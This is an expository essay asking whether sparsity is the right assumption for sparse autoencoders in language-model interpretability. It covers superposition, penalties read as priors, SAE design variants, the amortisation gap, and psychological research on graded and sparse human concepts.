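# Is Sparsity the Right Prior for Finding Human-Understandable Concepts Inside AI Models?

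## Features, sparse autoencoders and what the sparsity premise claims

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and computes its answer from the last of them. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers mean. One of its main tools since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites each list as a short list of concepts, for example that the text is about tennis, that it is in English, and that it describes a victory.

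A model may have learned a million concepts, but any one sentence involves only a handful of them, so a good description of the model's internal state should include only a handful. Sparse autoencoders depend on this premise, which researchers call sparsity. The term covers several different premises, and some of them can be true while others are false.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a vector for every token, typically with hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the activation, and its coordinates are the neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer with d neurons as placing every input at a point in a d-dimensional activation space.

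The natural first way to look for concepts in a model is to examine its neurons one at a time. This sometimes works in image models, where researchers have found neurons that respond to curves and little else, but it mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so we can infer little about the input from knowing that one is active.

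Perhaps the neuron is simply the wrong unit. A direction in activation space is a fixed mixture of neurons, and directions often behave better. The classic demonstration comes from word vectors, lists of numbers that stand for words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". The linear representation hypothesis generalises this. It holds that an activation x is a weighted sum of directions,

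x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …, or x = Σ zᵢaᵢ for short,

where each aᵢ is the fixed direction of one feature and the number zᵢ measures how strongly that feature is present. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, illustrate it with the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". The values for tennis, for each of the two players, for a championship match, for an event in England and for a decisive victory would all be above zero. The values for cats and for algebraic geometry would be zero, as would nearly everything else.

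A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not any tool has found it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat a feature as a function of the text alone, which could exist without any model. Neither definition requires people to understand the feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered defining features as human-understandable properties but hesitated, because a system such as the protein-folding model AlphaFold might discover a chemical structure that no chemist would at first recognise.

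*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some features are. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is a counterexample to the strong form. Many cases support the weak form, though the results depend heavily on which feature researchers try to read. In a model trained on the game Othello, a linear readout of black versus white discs was right 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while the same kind of readout for "my disc" versus "your disc" reached 99 per cent. Lee and colleagues also found that in much of the literature, researchers assume the hypothesis to justify their tools and do not test it.

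### More features than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. A language model surely needs to represent more concepts than a layer has neurons, so if concepts are directions, some of them must overlap. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent concepts, or features, as overlapping directions, and that this causes little interference because most features are absent most of the time.

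The simplest useful example has three features in two dimensions. The features are tennis, Korean text and DNA sequences. Their directions, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), are 120 degrees apart and point to the corners of a triangle. We read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation and that feature's direction, then replacing any negative result with zero.

| Features present | Activation | Raw readout: tennis, Korean, DNA | After removing negatives |
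|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tennis | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Tennis and Korean | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the readout is perfect. With two, it returns the right pair at half strength, and a better readout could restore the full values. With all three, the directions cancel, so the activation is the same as for an empty input and no readout can distinguish the two. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours. If the three directions stand for red, green and blue, a dark red and a medium salmon land on the same point, and we can tell them apart only by assuming that at most two of the three are present.

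The arrangement is tolerable because the features are rare. Suppose each of the three appears independently in one input in a hundred. About 3 inputs in 100 then contain at least one feature, and about 3 in 10,000 contain two or more, so the readout is wrong on roughly 1% of the inputs that contain any of them. If each feature appeared in half of all inputs, half of all inputs would contain at least two, and the scheme would be useless.

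Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such arrangements on their own. They trained tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and varied how often the features were absent. When features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

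The same tradeoff applies to larger layers. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k features are active at once, a number of neurons proportional to k² times the logarithm of the total number of features is enough to read every feature with a linear readout, and that not many fewer would suffice. The total number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the neurons required.

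Superposition remains a hypothesis for real language models. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons can be polysemantic even when no features overlap, and that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models is due to superposition.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

If activations are sums of a few directions from a large stock, one can try to recover the stock from the activations. In general this is impossible, since many long lists of feature values give the same short activation. It becomes possible when the long list is known to be mostly zeros, as the mathematics of compressed sensing makes precise. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does this approximately and with little compute. Researchers train it on activations recorded from the model, without any information about what the text means.

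The three directions above can serve as a miniature SAE. Let the model produce the activation x = (2, 0.2).

1. The encoder computes one score for each direction. Here the scores are 2, −0.83 and −1.17.
2. The negative scores become zero, which leaves the sparse code z = (2, 0, 0). The entries of this code are the latents. One of the three is active, so the L0, the count of active latents, is 1.
3. The decoder adds up the directions, each multiplied by its latent: 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0). This is the reconstruction.
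4. Comparing (2, 0) with the original (2, 0.2) gives a squared error of 0.04.

In symbols, z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c) and x̂ = Dz + b. ReLU replaces negatives with zero, W holds the encoder's weights, and b and c are constant offsets. The columns of D are the directions, which together form the dictionary. In the miniature, W repeats the directions in D and the offsets are zero; a real SAE learns all of these separately. Training starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them over a huge number of activations to lower the reconstruction error, while either penalizing active latents or setting a hard limit on their number. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and their main dictionary had 4,096 directions.

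A latent is one entry in a code that the SAE has learned, while a feature is something that the network represents. Researchers hope that the two match. Much of the literature, including Bricken and colleagues, uses "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume the match without noticing.

### From image patches to language models

Sparse coding began in neuroscience. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained an algorithm to describe natural images with few active elements. The learned elements resembled the receptive fields of simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex, which respond to edges at one orientation in a small part of the visual field. A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), studied codes with more elements than input dimensions, a setup that SAEs also use.

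Researchers applied the method to language by making word vectors sparse. Murphy and colleagues (2012) and Faruqui and colleagues (2015) did this by factorising matrices. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) used a sparse autoencoder to turn ordinary 300-number word vectors into sparse 1,000-number ones. To test readability, they took the four words with the highest values in a given dimension, mixed in one intruder, and asked people to spot it. People succeeded 23 per cent of the time with GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, and 68 per cent with the sparse version. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

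Bricken and colleagues then applied an SAE to a one-layer language model in 2023. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic's short account of that work, reports that a human rater who did not know which was which scored the latents as far more interpretable than the neurons. A year later, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's real activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The reconstructions had therefore left out information that GPT-4 uses to predict text.

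### Four things called sparsity

Sparsity can mean that few features are active on each input, which is the sense behind superposition, or that each feature is active on few inputs. In a grid with a row for every input, a column for every feature and a mark wherever a feature is active, the first sense means few marks per row and the second means few marks per column. People often treat the two as the same, and on average they are, because the rows and columns contain the same marks. But an individual feature can be active on every input even when each input has few active features. For example, if a model has 1,000 features, of which ten are active on every input and the rest hardly ever are, every row is about 99 per cent empty but ten columns are completely full.

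A penalty on total activity does not distinguish these cases. Subramanian and colleagues noticed this with the L1 penalty, a term in the training loss proportional to the sum of the latent values. For two latents that can each be on or off, the penalty is the same whether one is always on and the other never, or each is on for half of the words. The researchers wanted every word to have a few properties of its own, so they added loss terms to encourage this.

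The third sense of sparsity is sparse connections, meaning that each unit receives input from few others. This is independent of how many units are active. For example, if every unit copies one unit from the layer below, each has only one input, yet all the units may be active at once.

The fourth sense of sparsity comes from psychology. People asked to list the properties of a thing give a few characteristic ones. Subramanian and colleagues use the example of Pittsburgh, for which someone might mention the erratic weather and the large bridges but would not bother to say that it lacks the Statue of Liberty. They took this as a reason to expect sparse codes to be readable. But having few properties per concept does not imply having few features per input. A paragraph that compares twenty cities, with five attributes for each, could involve a hundred features even though every concept in it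 is sparse.

### Three claims that can come apart

Arguments for SAEs usually make three claims without separating them. The descriptive claim is that each of a model's activations combines only a few of the model's features. The recovery claim is that a sparsity penalty finds those features, and that the latents of a well-trained SAE are the model's own units. The readability claim is that sparse descriptions are easier for people to understand.

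Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some sense made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and left the question open. Peng and colleagues postulate the descriptive claim and derive a form of the recovery claim from it, under conditions on the data. Nobody can infer the descriptive claim from the fact that SAEs produce sparse codes, because they do so for any input. In the design of Gao and colleagues, the researcher even fixes the number of active latents beforehand. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, asks whether odd results reflect the network or a distortion that the SAE imposed.

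Suppose a model of proteins represents each protein with a handful of features out of many thousands, so the descriptive claim is true. Suppose also that these features come in pairs whose members always occur together in the training data. As Peng and colleagues note, no method could use that data to separate the two. An SAE would give each pair a single latent, so recovery would fail. If the features also match nothing that chemists have a name for, a short list of them is no easier to understand than a long one.

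Recovery can succeed even when the descriptive claim is false. For example, a layer could have two neurons and two features at right angles, each independently present at strength 1 in 60% of inputs. On average 1.2 of the two features are active, which is not sparse. Yet among two-direction dictionaries that rebuild every activation exactly without negative latent values, the one with the lowest total of latent values consists of the two true directions. Any other pair that can rebuild the activations has a wider angle between its directions and needs a larger total. This result is fragile. If a third latent is allowed, the lowest-total way to represent both features together is a single diagonal direction, with a total of 1.41 instead of 2. Again, the features need not mean anything to a person.

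A sparse code can be readable without revealing anything about how the vectors it encodes are built. If word vectors formed a smooth cloud with no sparse parts, an SAE with one latent for every word in the vocabulary could still give each word a code with a single active entry, and each latent could be labeled with its word. Subramanian and colleagues mention this extreme and remark that such codes would be highly interpretable but much worse in use. Gao and colleagues describe the same limit for language models, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly, but it would not be readable, because its latents would stand for single points in activation space instead of words.

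## How a sparsity penalty acts as a prior

A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can rebuild the same activation in endlessly many ways, so something has to choose among the codes. In sparse coding, a penalty makes the choice. The method looks for a dictionary D, and a code z for each activation x, that make

‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z)

as small as possible on average. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. R(z) is the penalty, and λ sets how much error we accept in exchange for a lower penalty. The usual choices for R are the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute latent values, and the L0 penalty, which counts the active latents.

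### From penalty to prior

The sparsity penalty is equivalent to an assumption about how the data arose. Olshausen and Field interpreted sparse coding this way in 1997, and *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) extended the interpretation to SAEs.

Suppose a random process produces each activation. It draws a code z from a distribution p(z), which is the prior, then computes Dz and adds Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every coordinate. The probability of x given z, called the likelihood, is then proportional to exp(−‖x − Dz‖²/2σ²). By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given the activation is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. The most probable code is the one that minimises the negative logarithm of that product:

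‖x − Dz‖²/2σ² − log p(z).

Multiplying the negative log posterior by 2σ² gives the sparse coding objective, with λR(z) in place of −2σ² log p(z). A penalty R therefore corresponds to the prior p(z) ∝ exp(−λR(z)/2σ²).

With the L1 penalty, this prior is a product with one factor exp(−λ|zᵢ|/2σ²) for each latent. Each factor is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially. If latents cannot be negative, only the right half of each distribution remains. A code drawn at random from this prior almost always has every latent active, most of them weakly. The zeros in L1 codes come from the peak, which makes zero the most probable value whenever the evidence for a latent is weak. The L1 penalty thus yields sparse codes even though its prior does not encode the descriptive claim that few features are present.

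An on-or-off prior expresses that claim directly. Suppose each latent is on with probability π, independently of the others, and has the value 1 when it is on. Turning a latent on replaces a factor of 1 − π in the prior with a factor of π, which adds log((1 − π)/π) to the negative log prior. This amount is the same for every active latent, so the prior gives the L0 penalty with λ = 2σ² log((1 − π)/π). The logarithm is 6.9 for a latent that is on in one input in a thousand, 2.2 for one input in ten, and zero for one in two. Above that rate the penalty is negative, because the latent is on more often than off. A single λ for the whole dictionary therefore assumes that all features are equally rare. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, avoid this assumption by learning a separate π for each latent.

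Real features also vary in strength. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) uses a prior with a lump of probability at exactly zero and a continuous spread above it. Finding the most probable code under such a prior requires searching through possible sets of active latents. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to pick ten latents out of 16,384, so SAEs use an approximation.

### What else the usual SAE assumes

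The decoder Dz + b gives every latent one fixed direction and adds up their contributions. A latent for "good" contributes the same thing whether or not a latent for "not" is also active, so any change of meaning needs its own direction. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis that also requires the directions to be nearly perpendicular.

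Most SAEs also forbid negative latent values. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) object in *AbsTopK* that this splits any concept with two poles, such as male and female, into two latents with opposite directions. Their SAE keeps the values of largest magnitude, whatever their sign, and one of its latents was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". When they used it to steer Qwen3-4B towards safer answers, the model's score on a safety benchmark rose from 17.0 to 81.3, slightly more than the 78.2 reached with an ordinary TopK SAE. But the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored unrelated features in opposite directions, and a signed latent would wrongly merge such a pair into one concept.

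The prior also treats latents as independent, which is less obvious. If the penalty is a sum of one term per latent, the prior is a product of one distribution per latent, so one latent being active doesn't make another more likely. The sum also runs over tokens, so the prior treats neighbouring words as unrelated too. Suppose two features each appear in one input in a hundred, and always together. An independent prior with π = 0.01 gives the pair a probability of one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times too low. Activating both latents adds 2 × log 99, or 9.2, to the penalty, while a single latent for the pair adds 4.6.

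### Why a combination can cost less than its parts

The L1 penalty favours merging even if the two features do not always occur together. Suppose one feature has direction (1, 0) and strength 3, and another has direction (0, 1) and strength 4. Their sum is the activation (3, 4), which has length 5. Two latents with the true directions reconstruct it with an L1 penalty of 3 + 4 = 7, while a single latent with direction (0.6, 0.8), which points along the activation, does so with a penalty of 5. Both reconstructions are exact, so the single latent has the lower total loss. If λ/2σ² is 1, the Laplace prior makes the merged code e² (about 7.4) times as probable.

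For any activation, if every direction has length 1, the L1 total of an exact reconstruction is at least the length of the activation, and only latents that point straight along the activation reach that minimum. If the lengths weren't fixed, an SAE could make every direction ten times longer and every latent value ten times smaller, which would cut the penalty without changing the reconstruction. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) fixes the lengths at 1 for this reason.

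A finite dictionary cannot hold a dedicated latent for every combination, so whether a combination gets one depends partly on how often it occurs. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the dictionary has one free slot. If the activation (3, 4) occurs in one token in a hundred, a dedicated latent lowers the average loss by about 0.002. Using the slot for a feature that the dictionary does not yet cover, with strength 1 and appearing in one token in a thousand, lowers the average loss by about 0.0009. Minimizing the loss therefore assigns the slot to the combination, even though the dictionary already covers both of its features.

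Under L1, the diagonal latent keeps its advantage even when the two strengths depart from the 3 to 4 ratio it fits. The activation (4, 3) again costs 7 with the two true latents, but only 5.5 with the diagonal latent at 3.75 and the horizontal one at 1.75. The L0 penalty counts two latents either way, so it favors the diagonal latent only when the strengths stay close to their usual ratio. L0 is therefore less prone to merging than L1, though not immune.

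A network might use a common combination of two features as a single unit, in which case the diagonal latent would be correct. But the arithmetic is the same if the network keeps the two features separate, so we can't tell which is true from finding such a latent in an SAE.

### ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

SAE designs differ in how they apply the penalty. Zhu and colleagues derived the common designs from a single problem, which is to find the code that minimizes the squared distance to the encoder's scores plus the penalty. With an L1 penalty, the solution subtracts λ/2 from each score u and replaces negative results with zero. This is a ReLU with a shifted threshold. With an L0 penalty and no negative values allowed, the solution keeps u unchanged if it exceeds √λ and sets it to zero otherwise. This function is called JumpReLU. TopK corresponds to a penalty that is zero for up to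 k active latents and infinite for more. BatchTopK applies the limit to the average number of active latents per token over a batch.

The table applies each rule to a token with scores 5, 3, 1.2 and 0.4, with λ = 1 and k = 2. For BatchTopK, the batch contains one other token, with scores 2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Design | What it penalises | Resulting code |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Total strength | 4.5, 2.5, 0.7, 0 |
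| JumpReLU with L0 | Each active latent, at any strength | 5, 3, 1.2, 0 |
| TopK | More than two active latents on a token | 5, 3, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK | More than two per token on average | 5, 3, 1.2, 0 (the other token keeps only its 2) |

L1 shrinks every latent, including those clearly present. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes it as a substitute for L0 that can be trained by gradient descent but makes reconstruction worse. L1 also penalizes a strongly present concept more than a faint one, which matters if concepts come in degrees. The other three designs do not penalize strength once a latent is active.

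These methods also have drawbacks. JumpReLU training penalizes the number of active latents, which does not change when a score moves slightly, so it has to approximate the gradient. Researchers may also need many training runs to find the λ that gives the sparsity they want. TopK lets them set the number directly, but it gives a comma as many latents as a technical term. BatchTopK limits the total across a batch instead, so some tokens can use more latents than others. A token's active latents then depend on which other texts are in the batch, so researchers replace the limit with one global threshold after training, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes. This change turns the model into a JumpReLU SAE.

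Lubana and colleagues worked out the prior behind each design. Under TopK, the number of active latents is always k. Under BatchTopK it varies around a fixed mean, and under JumpReLU it varies with no fixed mean. In all three, every set of active latents of a given size is equally probable, so the prior makes a code with latents for tennis and Wimbledon no more likely than one with latents for tennis and algebraic geometry.

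### The shapes an encoder can detect

The encoder adds assumptions beyond those in the penalty. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied the region of activation space in which a latent is active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when one weighted sum passes a threshold, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK latent is active when its score is among the k highest, so its region is made of wedges. A single ReLU or JumpReLU latent can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the rest. TopK requires that concepts lie at different angles and that each concept need the same number of latents.

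To test the effect of boundaries, the researchers generated clusters of points in two dimensions and treated each cluster as a concept. A flat boundary could separate the clusters far from the origin, but not those close to it. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent is active on all of a concept's points and on no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster but at most 0.5 on an inner one. TopK did only moderately well on both.

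Another experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions but had similar total variance. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than that cluster's dimension, so no small k worked for all five. ReLU and JumpReLU adapted by activating more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters.

Hindupur and colleagues then built an SAE, SpaDE, to handle both cases. Its encoder measures the distance from the activation to each of a set of learned points, then converts these distances into non-negative latent values that sum to 1, many of them zero. SpaDE scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. On activations from the image model DINOv2, its latents matched some image classes perfectly, including French horns and gas pumps.

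These experiments show that SAEs with similar sparsity can miss different concepts. Hindupur and colleagues conclude in their shorter account, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, that plots of reconstruction error against sparsity are not enough to compare designs. It is less clear how often this matters in language models. Every point in the synthetic data belonged to exactly one cluster, whereas superposition involves features that occur together and add up. The cap of 0.5 also applies to single latents, so someone who read several together might still identify the inner cluster.

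### One step instead of many

For each activation, classical sparse coding searches for the code that minimises the sparse coding objective. It computes scores, applies the penalty, rebuilds the activation, scores the remaining error, and repeats until the code stops changing. An SAE's encoder replaces this search with one learned step, a shortcut called amortisation. The SAE therefore does not find the minimising code, and the resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap.

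The earlier example with three directions, for tennis, Korean text and DNA sequences, shows where the gap comes from. When tennis and Korean are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the one-step code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which reconstructs only half of the activation. Scoring the remaining half and adding the result to the code gives (0.75, 0.75, 0). Another round gives (0.875, 0.875, 0), and with no penalty the code approaches the correct (1, 1, 0).

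Learning better encoder weights cannot close this gap. The tennis latent should equal 1 for tennis alone, for tennis with Korean and for tennis with DNA. Those three activations do not lie on one line, so the only weighted sum plus offset that equals 1 at all three is the constant 1, which would leave the latent active on every input. O'Neill and colleagues proved more generally that if two or more features can be active at once and there are more features than dimensions, an encoder of this form cannot recover every sparse code, even where compressed sensing guarantees that recovery is possible. For the on-or-off prior, Vafaii and colleagues proved that if a latent's direction partly overlaps another's, no function of a single weighted sum gives the exact probability that the latent is on. That probability depends on how much of the activation other latents already account for. Their proof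 does not cover TopK, where whether a latent is active depends on the values of the others.

The size of the gap varies. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a trained encoder with a method that also picks the highest-scoring latents in one pass, then calculates the values that best rebuild the activation. The two agreed on about 82 per cent of the active latents, and the recalculated values lowered the relative reconstruction error by 0.024. O'Neill and colleagues found that sparse coding recovered the true codes over 10 per cent better than an SAE on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions. They then trained three kinds of encoder on GPT-2 and had another language model explain the latents. The median score for the explanations was about 0.6 for both the SAE and iterative sparse coding, and 0.83 for an encoder with an extra layer. More thorough inference did not by itself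 make the latents more readable, although the researchers suspect that they had not tuned the iterative method well.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, asked whether the encoder or the dictionary caused SAE failures. They trained on synthetic data in which certain features never occurred together, then tested on those combinations. Iterative inference with the true dictionary let a classifier detect a chosen feature with about 97 per cent accuracy, even with 10,000 features. Iterative inference with the SAE's dictionary did hardly better than the SAE's own encoder, because many of the learned directions were wrong. Classical dictionary learning found good directions with a few hundred features but failed at 10,000. On Gemma-2-2B, where nobody knows the true dictionary, classical dictionary learning gave 95.8 per cent accuracy on text classification,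 against 94.6 for a TopK SAE and 95.6 for the raw activations.

Vafaii and colleagues changed both parts, combining iterative inference with a training rule that learns rare features faster. With 524,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, their best single latents detected concepts with 78.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.4 for the best one-step SAE trained on the same amount of data. Their lead was wider, 0.827 against 0.748, in a test of changing one attribute of an entity without changing the others. Another iterative method, which used a standard optimiser for the dictionary, did worse than the one-step SAEs on both tests, so iteration alone cannot explain the gains.

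Better inference would not change the result in the (3, 4) example either. Even a perfect search under L1 would choose the merged latent if the dictionary contained one, because its penalty of 5 is the minimum.

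## Whether human concepts are sparse, graded or dense

Sparsity concerns how often a concept applies, while gradedness concerns how strongly it applies when it does, so a graded concept can be very sparse. A dining chair is a better example of a chair than a beanbag, and a beanbag is a better one than a tree stump, but nearly everything else is not a chair. Brightness also comes in degrees, but it is dense because almost every scene has some. In an SAE, a latent for chairs could be zero on almost every input and take many different values on the rest, and an L0 penalty would not discourage this.

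Psychologists have studied for fifty years whether human concepts come in degrees and whether people build them from short lists of properties. Their findings are most relevant to the readability claim, which is about people. They are relevant to the descriptive claim only by analogy, because a model that learned from human text might organise its concepts as people do but need not.

### Typicality and family resemblance

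In the early 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how well items fitted their idea of a category such as fruit or furniture, and they did so reliably. They rated oranges near the top of the fruits and olives near the bottom, and they were quicker to confirm that typical items belonged to the category. Philosophers and psychologists had long assumed that a category has a definition, which a thing either meets or does not.

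Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for the source of these ratings. They took up Wittgenstein's suggestion that the members of a category can overlap as relatives do, without any trait common to all. For example, four items with the attributes AB, BC, CD and DE have no attribute common to all four. An item's score is the number of items that have its first attribute plus the number that have its second. BC and CD score 4, while AB and DE score 3, so BC and CD should seem the most typical.

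To test this, the researchers took 20 items from each of six categories and gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. The correlation between family resemblance scores and earlier typicality ratings ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Only four of the six categories had an attribute shared by all 20 items, and each of those had just one. In a further experiment with pictures of everyday objects such as cars, chairs and lamps, the correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.94.

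Each attribute in this study is all-or-none, such as having legs, but adding attributes up gives a graded result. A system could therefore have a graded concept of furniture with no furniture feature, using only a dozen on-or-off features that tables and chairs have and radios mostly lack. It could also have one furniture feature that varies in strength. The typicality ratings fit both, so we cannot use them to decide which to look for in a model. Rosch and Mervis did not claim that the mind stores discrete attributes, and allowed that these might be "an analytic myth".

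In Rosch and Mervis's counts, the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis thought people feel sure that all vehicles share many properties because they think of the best examples. Researchers often label a latent by looking at the inputs on which it is most active, which risks a similar mistake. If those inputs are typical members of a category, the label may describe something much narrower than what the latent responds to.

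### The odd-number reply

In *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983), Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman repeated the rating task with concepts that have definitions. People rated 3 a better odd number than 447, although they agreed that a number is either odd or not. Other studies found that people think 400 is a better even number than 798. Graded ratings therefore don't prove that membership is graded. They may reflect how easily people recognise an example or how often they meet it.

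Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people directly about category membership in *Natural categories* (1978). Thirty students decided in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. They agreed that typical items belonged, such as chairs in the furniture category, and that unrelated items, such as cucumbers, did not. For items in between, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers in the second session. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries.

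A similar objection applies to that conclusion. A student who wavers over bookends might believe there is a right answer but be unsure what it is. Educated adults are more likely to accept an equilateral triangle as a triangle than a scalene one, even though nobody thinks being a triangle is a matter of degree.

For sparsity, clear non-members such as cucumbers matter more than borderline cases such as bookends. If membership faded with distance from the best example, everything might be furniture to some tiny degree, and the concept would be dense. The students' firm and repeated "no" to unrelated items suggests that their membership is actually zero. The odd-number reply doesn't challenge this, but it affects how we should read a latent's values. A latent for odd numbers might be more active on 3 than on 447 simply because 3 is more common in text, and a reader who took the value as a degree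 of oddness would be wrong.

### Features or regions

Behind the dispute over typicality are two older pictures of what a concept is made of. Amos Tversky's feature-matching model, from 1977, treats each object as a set of features. If A and B are the feature sets of objects a and b, the similarity of a to b is

s(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A),

where f measures the importance of a set of features and θ, α and β are weights. Shared features raise similarity, and features that only one object has lower it. Features that both objects lack have no effect, so nobody needs to represent the fact that a chair and a table are both not birds. This makes the model a natural partner for sparse codes.

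It also explains why people find North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. Suppose someone knows four facts about North Korea and ten about China, three of which are true of both, and every fact counts equally. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.5 − 0.7 = 1.8, but that of China to North Korea is 3 − 3.5 − 0.1 = −0.6. An ordinary distance can't capture this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

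Roger Shepard instead treated objects as points in a continuous space, where similarity falls with distance. Peter Gärdenfors developed this into a theory of concepts in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), in which a natural concept such as "red" is a convex region. This means that if two shades are red, every shade between them is red too. The best examples lie near the middle of the region, which explains why some examples are more typical than others without needing a list of features. Every colour has some hue, saturation and brightness, so there is no reason to expect zeros when a colour is described in these terms.

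A region can also be hard for a single latent to pick out when it lies between other regions, as "lukewarm" lies between cold and hot. The inner clusters of Hindupur and colleagues were hard to pick out in the same way. But Gärdenfors groups dimensions into domains such as colour, shape and temperature, and many things have no position in most domains. A prime number, for example, has no colour. A code that followed his theory would therefore be sparse across domains and dense within each. This arrangement also matters for concept manifolds in models.

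A continuous space can represent a small set of concepts well. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), people chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a reference word. The researchers used 3,600 such judgments about 30 words to place the words in three dimensions, without pushing the coordinates towards zero. Distances in this space predicted 75 per cent of the judgments they had held back, which was also how often people agreed with one another. A vocabulary much larger than 30 words might need more dimensions, though, most of them relevant to only some words.

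Such spaces can be useful even when their dimensions are hard to interpret. Rosch and Mervis scaled similarity ratings for five of their categories and found the most typical items near the centre. Family resemblance scores correlated with closeness to the centre at 0.89 or more, but the researchers had difficulty interpreting the dimensions. This slightly supports the readability claim, because it suggests that a dense description can be accurate even if its axes mean nothing to the people whose judgments produced it.

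### What people list and what they leave out

Attribute lists look like the most direct evidence that human concepts are sparse. Ken McRae and colleagues (2005) asked hundreds of people to name properties of 541 objects and collected 2,526 different properties. A similar study by Devereux and colleagues (2014) collected 5,929 properties for 638 objects. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, ranked the properties from the 2014 study by how many of 413 objects they applied to. The hundredth most common property applied to only 23 objects, under 6 per cent, and nearly all the others were at least as rare.

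But people do not list everything they know. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) note in *VICE* that someone may mention that a thing lives in Florida but forget to say that it is an animal. Zheng and colleagues add that people overlook many valid properties when they are given no context, such as that a tomato can be thrown. Rosch and Mervis partly corrected for this by having two judges credit an attribute to other items it was obviously true of, but the judges could not add attributes that nobody had listed.

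People are also especially likely to leave out properties that nearly everything has, because these are of little use for telling things apart. Attribute lists are therefore least reliable for dense concepts, and a dense concept's absence from the lists is poor evidence that people lack it.

In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated thousands of words on nine scales, including how familiar a word is and how pleasant its meaning is. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used these ratings for about 4,442 words. Nearly every word has some familiarity and some pleasantness, so at least a few human concepts are both graded and dense.

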